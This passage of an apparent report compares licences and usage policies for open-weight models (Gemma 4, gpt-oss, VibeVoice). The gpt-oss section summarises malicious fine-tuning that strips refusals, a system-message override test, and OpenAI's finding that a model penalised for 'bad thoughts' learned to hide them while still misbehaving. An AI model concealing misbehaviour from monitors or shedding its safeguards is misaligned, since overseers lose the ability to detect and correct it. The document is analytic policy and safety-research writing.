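The terms incorporate Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids using the model for crime, harassment, malware, deceptive impersonation and sexually explicit content, including sexual chatbots. It also forbids automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in fields such as lending, housing, employment and insurance. A bank that wanted to use Gemma to help sort loan applications would have needed legal advice on how much human involvement was enough to comply.

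Google reserved the right to change this policy. Ai2 promises that changes to its guidelines will not affect models people have already obtained, but Google made no such promise. A company could build a product on Gemma and later find that Google had prohibited that use. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it has no remote access to a model on someone else's computer.

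Like the ImpACT licences, the terms required anyone who shared Gemma to pass the restrictions on. Distributors had to write the restrictions into an enforceable agreement, provide a copy of Google's terms and include a notice file. The same duties applied to modified versions and to other models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly.

Many developers did not comply. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that when a Gemma derivative had a different licence from the original, it was most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. Use restrictions were lost more often when models became part of software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that software projects kept a machine-learning licence with use restrictions in only 0.4% of cases. Someone who found one of these projects would probably have assumed that any use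 was allowed.

### What changed with Gemma 4

On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, gave three reasons: autonomy, control and clarity. Developers could modify the models as they saw fit, run them privately on their own machines and build products "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The main launch announcement, Google's *Gemma 4*, said the company was responding to user feedback and promised customers "digital sovereignty", meaning complete control over their data, infrastructure and models.

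The new licence covers downloaded models. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's forum, the developer Dawid_M asked which rules applied to a home-made tool that used Gemma through Google's servers. According to the reply, Google's terms of service and Prohibited Use Policy still governed that kind of access. Google therefore dropped its prohibitions for downloaded models but kept them for access through its servers, where it can shut off an account.

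Google also removed a reference to its Prohibited Use Policy from the model card. In the card for an earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n* (2025), the paragraph on malicious use referred readers to the policy for a list of forbidden uses. The new card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, has almost the same paragraph without that sentence, and Google did not add a list of out-of-scope uses in its place.

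The Gemma 4 card describes intended uses, such as writing, research and summarising documents, and warns that the model may give incorrect or outdated information. It encourages developers to "exercise caution", add safeguards that suit their products, keep monitoring for bias and follow privacy law. It links to Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit for more detailed guidelines.

The card also lists five kinds of content that Google tries to prevent its models from generating: child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. These categories resemble parts of the old policy, but they describe what Google trained and tested the model to avoid, not what developers should avoid. For example, a developer who wants to build a sexual chatbot can infer that Gemma 4 will be a poor starting point, but can't tell from the card whether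 Google would object.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company divides safety work with developers. Google tested the models without safety filters, to see how they behaved on their own, and reported few violations of its content policies. It says safe applications need a "system-level approach" suited to each use, and encourages developers to configure safeguards for their own product policies. Google says it remains committed to monitoring how people use its models after release, but the report doesn't explain how it could monitor private copies.

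### Possible motives

Both organisations said that they were responding to users. Ai2 described three kinds of research that had led to the change. Google referred only to feedback, although the press described a similar complaint. Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes a report from the technology site Ars Technica that Google had acknowledged developers' frustration with AI licensing. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the release "a huge milestone". *Google Launches Truly Open Source Gemma 4*, an article in the trade press, presents the change as a response to long-standing criticism.

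Much of that criticism concerns the cost of legal review. A company's lawyers usually know Apache 2.0 already, but they have to read a custom licence in full and check it again whenever it changes. White (2025) argues in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* that the growing number of incompatible licences creates friction and legal uncertainty. White, who works at the Linux Foundation, was promoting OpenMDW, a new permissive licence for AI models. *Gemma 4's Real Upgrade Isn't the Benchmarks. It's the License* (2026), a blog post, calls the cost a "license tax" and suggests that it drove teams from Gemma to models from Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen, but gives no data on how many teams made that choice.

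NVIDIA's trial page for one Gemma model refers users to five documents: the terms of the trial service, NVIDIA's own model licence, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Prohibited Use Policy. Anyone who wants to know whether a use is allowed has to work out how the five apply together.

Gemma became popular even under the old terms. By the time Gemma 4 launched, developers had downloaded the earlier models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Nobody knows how much higher those numbers would have been under Apache 2.0. Google has a commercial reason to want more users, since it used the launch announcement to invite developers who outgrow their own hardware to move to Google Cloud.

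Competition from China probably added to the pressure. Qwen accounted for 19.2% of the popular Hugging Face models counted by Chae and colleagues, and Gemma for 3.4%. Qwen's permissive licence can't explain the whole difference, because Alibaba also offers a great many models. Chinese models also ranked higher on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's blind comparisons of answers. In June 2026, Google's technical report listed seven open-weight entries above its largest Gemma 4 model, all from Chinese developers, although those models were many times larger. Google's announcements do not mention Chinese competitors, so their influence on the licence change is an inference.

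Another possible motive is the prestige of the term "open source". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition for software, a licence may not discriminate against any field of endeavour, with business and genetic research given as examples. The rule has no exception for harmful fields, so a licence that forbids weapons work fails, just like one that forbids commercial use. The rule makes licences predictable, because a developer who combines dozens of components doesn't have to check whether each author disapproves of the product.

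Supporters of use restrictions think this predictability does not justify dropping them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) credits RAILs with advancing the public interest by prohibiting harmful applications, though it considers them insufficient without broader oversight. It also notes that experts have not agreed on how open-source principles should apply to model weights.

Google emphasised that the Open Source Initiative had approved Gemma 4's new licence. Gemma 4 itself is still not open source under the Initiative's separate definition for AI, because Google describes the training data only in general terms. Wanting to call a model open source is a motive that fits Ai2 better. It already published OLMo's data and code, so use restrictions would have been an obvious remaining obstacle. However, Ai2 did not give this reason when it changed Dolma's licence.

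Both organisations may also have concluded that their restrictions were unenforceable, for the reasons Henderson and Lemley set out. Ai2 knew about this difficulty before it issued its first ImpACT licence, so this alone can't explain why it changed course a few months later. Ai2 says it learned in the meantime that the licence was hindering legitimate research.

Finally, a permissive licence can bring legal advantages. The EU AI Act exempts some providers from documentation duties if they use a "free and open-source" licence, and White advertised OpenMDW as meeting that description. The exemption may have mattered to Google, which changed its licence eight months after the duties began to apply in August 2025. It is less likely to explain Ai2's switch, which came more than a year before the duties applied. Neither organisation mentioned the exemption in its announcements.

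User complaints are the best-supported explanation for both changes. For Google, the commercial benefit of attracting those users is a plausible reason for listening to them, and competition made listening more urgent. The evidence for the other motives is mostly timing and opportunity.

### What the providers gave up

Critics can object that Ai2 and Google gave up a legal claim for convenience. Even a doubtful claim has some value, since a cautious company might have deleted a model if Ai2 had demanded it under an ImpACT licence. Under Apache 2.0, Ai2 can criticise the company publicly but can't accuse it of breaking the licence. The revised Apache licence that Chae and colleagues propose includes an acceptable use policy, which would restore the claim.

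A defender of permissive licences can reply that the claim was worth very little in practice. Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuits over such terms, and the restrictions were almost never carried over into finished software. Careful users still had to read the terms and pass them on. Laws against fraud, harassment and discrimination still apply to people who use Gemma 4 or OLMo.

The critics have a stronger point about norms. An engineer uneasy about a plan to use Gemma 3 for automated tenant screening could show a manager the sentence that forbade it. With Gemma 4, the engineer can cite only the advice to exercise caution and the general warnings about bias. Chae and colleagues suggest ways to discourage misuse without going to court, such as asking users to acknowledge safety information before a download and letting them report abuse. Neither requires a binding licence, but people can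 report violations more easily if the provider has defined them.

Google could have kept its old list as advice, as Ai2 did, but Ai2's guidelines contradict its licence by listing things users "may not" do that the licence permits. Google's approach avoids this contradiction but gives developers less direction. A provider could avoid both problems by publishing a detailed list and stating plainly that it is a recommendation. OpenAI instead released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a one-sentence usage policy.

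### Terms for leading open models in 2026

Other providers still write their own licences, sometimes for commercial reasons largely unrelated to harmful uses. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The added condition requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The company wrote a separate licence for Kimi K3, the *Kimi K3 License* (Moonshot AI, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) issued a new version of its own model agreement on the day Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The agreement allows commercial use and treats any use of the material as acceptance of the terms.

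| Model | Licence | Conditions and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Model card with intended uses and limits, and a link to a developer toolkit; no list of prohibited uses |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Apache 2.0 | No use restrictions in the licence |
| Qwen, most models (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | Usage policy on Alibaba's website, which the model cards do not mention |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Meta's own | "Limited commercial terms"; model card |
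| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Moonshot AI's own | Begins with a free grant of permission, like the MIT licence |
| Models under the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | NVIDIA's own | Commercial use and modified versions allowed; anyone who uses a model accepts the terms |

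## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a one-sentence usage policy and a long model card

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The larger needs a single high-end graphics processor and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), comes close on reasoning tests to o4-mini, a model OpenAI then offered through its own servers. OpenAI published the weights under Apache 2.0, with a long model card and a usage policy of two sentences, one stating aims and one imposing an obligation. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them, and the results contributed to the decision to publish.

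OpenAI calls the models "open-weight", which is more accurate than VentureBeat's description of them as open source. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry, the Apache licence covers only the weights.

### What users agree to

OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* is a text file that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI first says it hopes people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically" and with as much control as possible. It then states its only requirement, which is that by using the model, "you agree to comply with all applicable law". The version for the larger model is 201 bytes long.

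The gpt-oss policy requires only that users obey the law, which they have to do anyway. Llama's policy forbids military work, and Google's old Gemma terms forbade sexual chatbots. The gpt-oss policy allows both wherever they are legal. Someone who used gpt-oss to recreate the chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips would breach the policy only if doing so broke a law.

The words "you agree" could still have some legal effect, because they turn a duty to the public into a promise to OpenAI. If a user committed fraud with the model, OpenAI might claim breach of contract, whether or not the victim sued or the state prosecuted. But the policy treats use of the model as agreement, which a court might not accept, and OpenAI would have to prove a loss of its own. The promise is worth very little in court, because the policy sets no penalty, gives OpenAI no right to end the licence and doesn't require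 users to pass the terms on.

On a help page from August 2026, OpenAI describes Apache 2.0 as allowing broad use "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy", which suggests that the policy limits the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow such limits. The conflict matters less for OpenAI's policy than for Ai2's guidelines, which disallow lawful activities such as political campaigning. A copyright licence does not give users permission to commit fraud, so OpenAI's policy does not take any permission away from law-abiding users.

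Users must also work out which laws count as "applicable law." Satirizing a head of state may be a crime in one country and protected speech in another. Someone who used gpt-oss to write banned criticism of an authoritarian government would be using it democratically, as OpenAI hopes, but breaking the promise to obey the law.

The policy's exact wording seems to have mattered little in practice. The smaller model's policy originally named the larger model, so read literally, it had users of the smaller model agree to obey the law when using the larger one. OpenAI corrected the name in *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, which credits a Hugging Face user called Enes as co-author.

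On its help page, OpenAI also invites people to report gpt-oss content that "violates our policies". It doesn't specify which policies, and the gpt-oss policy contains no rules about content. Like Meta, OpenAI depends on such reports to learn about misuse of copies that people run themselves.

### Work for downstream developers

When OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that developers will need extra safeguards "in some contexts", it doesn't specify the contexts or the safeguards. Other parts of the card are specific enough to act on:

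- Filter, moderate or summarise the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, before showing any of it to users.
- Do not expect a system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions, to restrain users as well as it would with o4-mini.
- Fine-tune the model against any jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get past its refusals, that turn up in use.
- Use the chat format from the models' training, and remove the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation.
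- Do not use the models to diagnose or treat disease.

The advice about chains of thought follows from how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. It therefore did not penalise the reasoning of either gpt-oss model, so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. As a result, the reasoning can contain false statements, offensive language or information that the developer told the model to withhold. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a developer forbids the model to say "5" in any form. The model discusses the number in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, so displaying the reasoning would show users what the developer wanted to withhold.

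OpenAI also measured how often the models obey a system message when a user pushes against it. In one test, the user tries to make the model say "access granted" although the system message forbids it. The larger model resisted in 78% of cases and the smaller one in 64%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). A bank that planned to use a system message to keep customers away from confidential data could conclude that it needs a separate access control.

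The figures on factual errors are just as useful. Without web access, the larger model got 78% of the short factual questions in one test wrong, and the smaller model got 91% wrong. OpenAI notes that searching for information tends to reduce such errors. It doesn't tell developers to add a search tool, but a careful reader would probably conclude that they should.

The medical warning is harder to apply because the card doesn't explain where giving health information ends and diagnosis begins. The warning also comes directly after a passage reporting that the larger model nearly matches o3, a stronger hosted model, on a test of health conversations. OpenAI hopes the release will make "health intelligence" more widely accessible, especially where money is short. A developer in a country with few doctors might reasonably read this as encouragement to build a health assistant.

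OpenAI doesn't help individual developers follow this advice. According to its help page, it provides no hands-on support for gpt-oss on other people's systems and refers developers to community forums. A hospital with its own engineers and lawyers may manage well without that support, but a student who puts a chatbot online over a weekend has the same responsibilities and may never read the model card.

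### Training the model to do harm

Providers of earlier open-weight models usually measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that determined attackers will modify the model before using it. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore modified gpt-oss-120b themselves, a process they called "malicious fine-tuning".

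OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

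The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which didn't reduce its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology and another on cybersecurity, and kept both private.

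OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High capability, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was also below High capability.

In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest of OpenAI's own tests. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model scored below o3 on every test and, without hints, completed none of the attacks on simulated networks. Many of its failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability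 in either field.

The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further biology tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI added them to its own comparisons. On most tests, it found that at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not maliciously fine-tuned the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

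This part of OpenAI's case depended on what its competitors had already released. If each provider shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, these small increases could add up to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that providers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

The tests also showed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals with further training, so the refusal scores in the model card apply only to copies that nobody has modified in this way. As another precaution, OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in the training data, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts.

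### Evidence before an irreversible decision

A usage policy takes effect only after the release, and only if people choose to follow it. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would ignore every document and remove every refusal. OpenAI could therefore use their results to assess the risk from people who ignore the policy, while it could still keep the weights private. A High result wouldn't automatically have stopped the release, because OpenAI also considered other evidence. But the framework requires strong safeguards for models at that level, and OpenAI had just seen how easily an attacker could remove the safeguards built into the weights.

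The results only estimate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small data sets and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the material that OpenAI had filtered out. They calculated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level security challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker who searches public code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

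After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety issues in it, and promised to publish a report and a data set. Such findings can improve later models and warn developers who already have a copy of the model.

### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details about the training, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. In response, it added training data on laboratory mistakes, created a new test and tried stronger tools in cybersecurity.

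METR (2025) made 17 recommendations in a review whose scope it calls "intentionally narrow". Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. The review therefore did not cover fraud or harassment, or consider whether OpenAI should release the model. It can support OpenAI's account of its testing, but it isn't an endorsement of the release.

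One rejected recommendation could have affected the conclusion. A reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA, a test about mistakes in published laboratory procedures, from the criteria for High capability because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. The modified gpt-oss's poor performance on that kind of task was one of OpenAI's main reasons for placing the model below the threshold. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a unique signal. The company had other evidence, since every model also fell short of the expert benchmark on OpenAI's new test, which used unpublished procedures that the models couldn't have seen in training.

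### Classifiers for developers

In October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models that can do some of the work it had left to developers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as allowed and forbidden. A developer gives the classifier a written policy and a piece of text. The classifier returns a judgment and its reasoning, and the developer decides what to do with them. A gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site could use one to find fake reviews.

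Conventional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and need retraining when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer only has to edit the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". The developer must therefore decide what counts as harmful, whereas Meta decides this for Llama's users in its use policy.

OpenAI tested the classifiers by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger classifier scored 46.3%, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b 32.5%, and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%. OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The new classifiers are also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives, so OpenAI suggests using a small, fast classifier to select the content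 that needs a closer look. In some of OpenAI's own launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power. A small company would need to devote a similar share of its own computing power to match OpenAI's protections.

The classifiers are not meant for conversation with users, but OpenAI tested them as chatbots because it knew people could use them that way. It did not repeat the malicious fine-tuning because it reasoned that the earlier results still applied, since it had added no biology or cybersecurity data.

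There is little evidence of how widely developers have adopted the classifiers. SafetyKit, Tomoro, Discord and ROOST helped with early testing, but they may not have gone on to use the classifiers in their products. ROOST and Discord also weren't entirely independent of OpenAI. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, ROOST is a $27 million non-profit for online safety tools that OpenAI founded with Google, Discord and Roblox. Microsoft's customers can get the smaller classifier through Microsoft Foundry's catalogue page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, but that doesn't show that they use it. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how many developers put a classifier in front of gpt-oss, so it doesn't show how often developers followed the advice about extra safeguards.

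### Privacy Filter and the unchanged policy

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds names, addresses, passwords and other private information in text so that developers can remove it. OpenAI presented it as "practical infrastructure" for building with AI safely. Like gpt-oss, it has an Apache 2.0 licence, but its guidance is more detailed.

In the section on out-of-scope uses and misuse in the filter's model card, OpenAI (2026) warns developers not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance. "Misuse" here means careless reliance, such as publishing a document because the filter found nothing in it. OpenAI recommends that developers test the filter on their own kind of text, fine-tune it where local rules differ, and have people check the results in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. Such advice is easier to write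 for a tool with one purpose than for a general model like gpt-oss.

OpenAI did not tighten its policy for gpt-oss in the year after the release. The help page from August 2026 still refers to the same usage policy and covers only gpt-oss and the safeguard classifiers. Hosted products such as GPT-6.1 Sol topped OpenAI's list of releases in early November 2026.

### Testing and guidance as a substitute for use restrictions

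One could argue from this case that thorough testing and good advice to developers make use restrictions unnecessary. The argument is convincing for catastrophic misuse. A licence will not stop someone planning a biological attack, so a provider loses almost nothing by leaving out use restrictions. Testing can at least give the provider a reason to withhold a dangerous model.

But a test can support a release only while the model stays below the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its hosted model Astra was its first to reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards, which a provider cannot maintain once it has published the weights. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that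 even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace, and that providers would need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful fine-tuning.

The argument is also weaker for ordinary harms. Fraud, harassment and impersonation don't require expert knowledge of biology or computer security, and a model far below the High threshold can still write a convincing fake letter from a bank. OpenAI did test whether its models refuse hateful and illegal requests, but the results offer little reassurance about modified copies.

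Use restrictions wouldn't stop a fraudster either. They matter more to a cautious company considering something harmful but legal, such as an undisclosed imitation of a public figure in a place with no law against it. Meta's Llama policy forbids impersonation without consent, while OpenAI's policy requires only that the company obey the law. Henderson and Lemley, who want legislatures rather than companies to decide such questions, might prefer OpenAI's approach, but it leaves people unprotected wherever the legislature has not yet acted.

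Providers can combine safety testing with their own licence terms or usage guidance. Meta tested Muse Spark Open for severe risks and released it under its own licence, and OpenAI could have added a list of discouraged uses to the gpt-oss model card without changing the licence.

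## Microsoft's VibeVoice: withdrawn after uses outside its stated purpose

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that reads a script aloud in voices the user supplies. It used the permissive MIT licence and listed unwelcome uses on the model card, a combination OpenAI chose not to use for gpt-oss. Ten days later Microsoft deleted the code and the larger of the model's two versions, then explained that people had used VibeVoice in ways it had not intended. Other developers had already made copies, which the licence allowed them to share. In December Microsoft released a new VibeVoice model without the part that lets users supply a voice.

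### How VibeVoice copies a voice

*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for podcasts and audiobooks that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. The user provides a script and a recording of each speaker's voice. An acoustic tokenizer converts each recording into numbers that represent the sound of the voice. A language model combines these numbers with the script, and further components turn the result into speech. The process is the same whoever the speaker is, and no step checks that they agreed to the use of their voice.

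Microsoft researchers built versions of VibeVoice around language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They asked 24 people to listen to about six hours of audio each and rate six models. The larger VibeVoice scored highest for realism, ahead of commercial systems from Google and ElevenLabs. It also imitated voices better than the smaller version, scoring 0.692 against 0.548 on a measure of similarity to the original recording.

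The realistic speech that makes a podcast pleasant can also make a fraudulent phone call convincing. In a short passage on risks, Peng and colleagues warned that people could use VibeVoice for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and said it was for research and development only. They tested the quality of the speech, whereas OpenAI had also tested what a malicious user could do with gpt-oss.

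### The withdrawal

Microsoft put the code on GitHub and the weights on Hugging Face, adding the larger model on 26 August. According to *VibeVoice* (2025), a community backup of the project, Microsoft deleted the larger model and the whole GitHub repository on 4 September. The next day it restored the repository without the code and posted a statement saying it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

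In the statement, Microsoft also said that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No provider can be confident of that with a model that runs on other people's computers. A December version of the project's GitHub page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), still included the promise. Microsoft later rewrote the entry without changing its date. In the newer version, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company says only that it has removed the speech-generation code.

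Microsoft did not publish the incidents or say in its statement how many there were, who was involved, or whether anyone was harmed. The stated intent was research, so using VibeVoice to narrate an ordinary advertisement would have been inconsistent with it, as would using it for fraud. In the *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation, the installation instructions have been replaced with the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse". That sounds more serious than "instances", but Microsoft gave no examples or figures there either. It also didn't explain how it learned of the misuse. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the response was proportionate or which of the card's warnings people had ignored.

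The withdrawal was also incomplete. About a year after the release, people could still download the smaller model's weights from Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face. The smaller model also accepts voice recordings. Microsoft may have left it up because it imitates voices less well, but the company gave no reason.

### A model card that contradicts the licence

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material "without restriction". It does not mention research, consent or impersonation.

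The model card, Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, describes a much narrower permission. It says the model "is limited to research purpose use" and that the release is "not intended or licensed" for several other purposes. These include:

- imitating a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent", whether for satire, advertising, ransom or getting past a voice check
- presenting generated audio as a genuine recording of real people or events
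- converting voices live during phone or video calls

OpenAI's warning about medical diagnosis describes only what gpt-oss is intended for. Microsoft used the word "licensed", which made its statement a claim about what users have permission to do. But the MIT licence had already permitted all of those uses, as far as Microsoft's own rights were concerned.

The card also lists any use "prohibited by MIT License" as out of scope, but that licence doesn't prohibit any use. Its only condition is that people who distribute copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Someone who hasn't read the licence could easily conclude from this line that the licence contains a list of forbidden uses, perhaps the one on the card.

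The card is inconsistent about commercial use as well. Microsoft limits the model to research, but then says it does not recommend commercial use "without further testing and development". This implies that a company may use the model commercially once it has done that work.

Some entries on the list are technical limits rather than harmful uses. For example, the release is "not intended or licensed" for generating background music because the model handles only speech. Yet VibeVoice sometimes adds music that users didn't request, which the *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation calls "a little easter egg we left for you". The entry reads more naturally as advice that the model makes music badly than as a licence restriction on a feature Microsoft says it left for users. But the same words introduce the neighbouring entry on impersonation, which would then seem to be advice too.

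Microsoft could argue that it published the card and the licence together, so nobody who read both could honestly believe it had permitted ransom calls. A court might have some sympathy for that argument. But developers choose the MIT licence because its meaning is settled, and a court might well resolve any conflict between the two documents against Microsoft. Even if the card did narrow the permission, Microsoft would face the same difficulties with copyright and contract law as Meta does with Llama.

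Readers resolved the contradiction in different ways. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio*, a news report on the launch, listed "restrictions barring impersonation" among the safeguards. Developers who wanted to share the model relied on the licence. On *VibeVoice*, a page offering a copy of the deleted larger model, LeeAeron argues that the MIT licence permits redistribution and invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. The page also reproduces Microsoft's full list of out-of-scope uses.

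A careful reader could reasonably conclude that the licence permits any use and that the card states Microsoft's wishes. The contradiction matters most to someone planning a lawful use, such as satire, that the card lists alongside ransom. A lawyer might tell a comedian that the card probably creates no legal duty, but a comedian without a lawyer may give up the idea.

### Three protections and who controls them

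Microsoft's model card lists three measures against misuse. Two work through the audio, and the third works only if Microsoft can see what users are doing.

The software adds a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", to every audio file. Listeners can understand it without special equipment or help from Microsoft. But the software runs on the user's computer, and Microsoft can't check whether a recording in circulation still has the disclaimer. The disclaimer is most useful with honest users who might otherwise forget to tell their audience that the audio is AI-generated.

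The software also adds an inaudible watermark that can confirm a recording came from VibeVoice. Adding it also depends on the user's copy, while checking for it seems to depend on Microsoft, because the card refers people to a contact address. Someone who received a suspicious call would need a recording of it, would have to suspect VibeVoice in particular, and would then have to wait for an answer. A match would identify the model, which thousands of people may have, but not the caller. A recording without the watermark could still be fake, since VibeVoice is one of many speech models.

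The third measure is logging. The card says Microsoft logged hashed requests to the model and used them to detect patterns of abuse. Hashing turns each request into a code that hides its content but can reveal repeated requests. Microsoft could do this for the online demonstration it offered at launch, but a downloaded copy doesn't need to send requests to Microsoft, and the card doesn't mention any software that reports back. Because the claim appears on a page for downloadable weights, readers could wrongly conclude that Microsoft monitors how people use their own copies.

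Microsoft left the logging claim out of the card for its December model, but other people's copies of the old card still contain it. An account called vibevoice repackaged the larger model to work with Hugging Face's standard software and kept the claim that "we have" logged requests, although Microsoft doesn't run the account's page. The account removed the contact details, so readers who want to check a watermark can't find out from the page whom to ask.

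### What the withdrawal achieved

Microsoft had reason to expect that copies of VibeVoice, which had been available for ten days, would survive. In April 2024 its researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it by then and uploaded it again elsewhere.

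The community backup appeared on the day of the deletion, with code that its maintainers had copied about two days earlier. It grew into a separate project, vibevoice-community (2025), which offers both original models and has added tools for fine-tuning them to new languages and voices. Its app has an optional setting that turns voice cloning off. The project's front page mentions the MIT licence but leaves out the section on risks from Microsoft's page. The licence allows this omission, as with C in the earlier example.

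Microsoft had little basis for demanding that these developers stop, because it had authorised everyone to use and copy the model under the MIT licence. When Meta sent takedown requests over the leaked Llama weights, it could at least say it had never authorised the copies. Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence does not state that its permission is irrevocable, but it also has no procedure for cancelling that permission. Microsoft's statement did not mention the licence.

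The withdrawal probably still had some effect. Anyone who now wants the larger model has to find and trust a stranger's copy, which will put off casual users and companies with strict rules about software. Hugging Face recorded 268,239 downloads in a month for Microsoft's December model and 64 for LeeAeron's copy of the deleted one, which suggests that an official page matters a great deal. However, that copy is only one of several, and people who want a new model may not want an old one. Microsoft published no figures on misuse before or after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal's effect on harm is unknown.

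By deleting its code, Microsoft also gave up the place where developers would have looked for updates and warnings, and a group with different priorities took over that role. Researchers who had followed the model card lost the official version too.

### Preset voices

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* card for this model, the company removed the acoustic tokenizer so that users could not prepare their own voices. Users choose from voices that Microsoft has already converted into the form the model needs. Microsoft said this would reduce the risk of deepfakes and help the model start speaking quickly. Within two weeks Microsoft had added voices in nine more languages and 11 styles of English voice.

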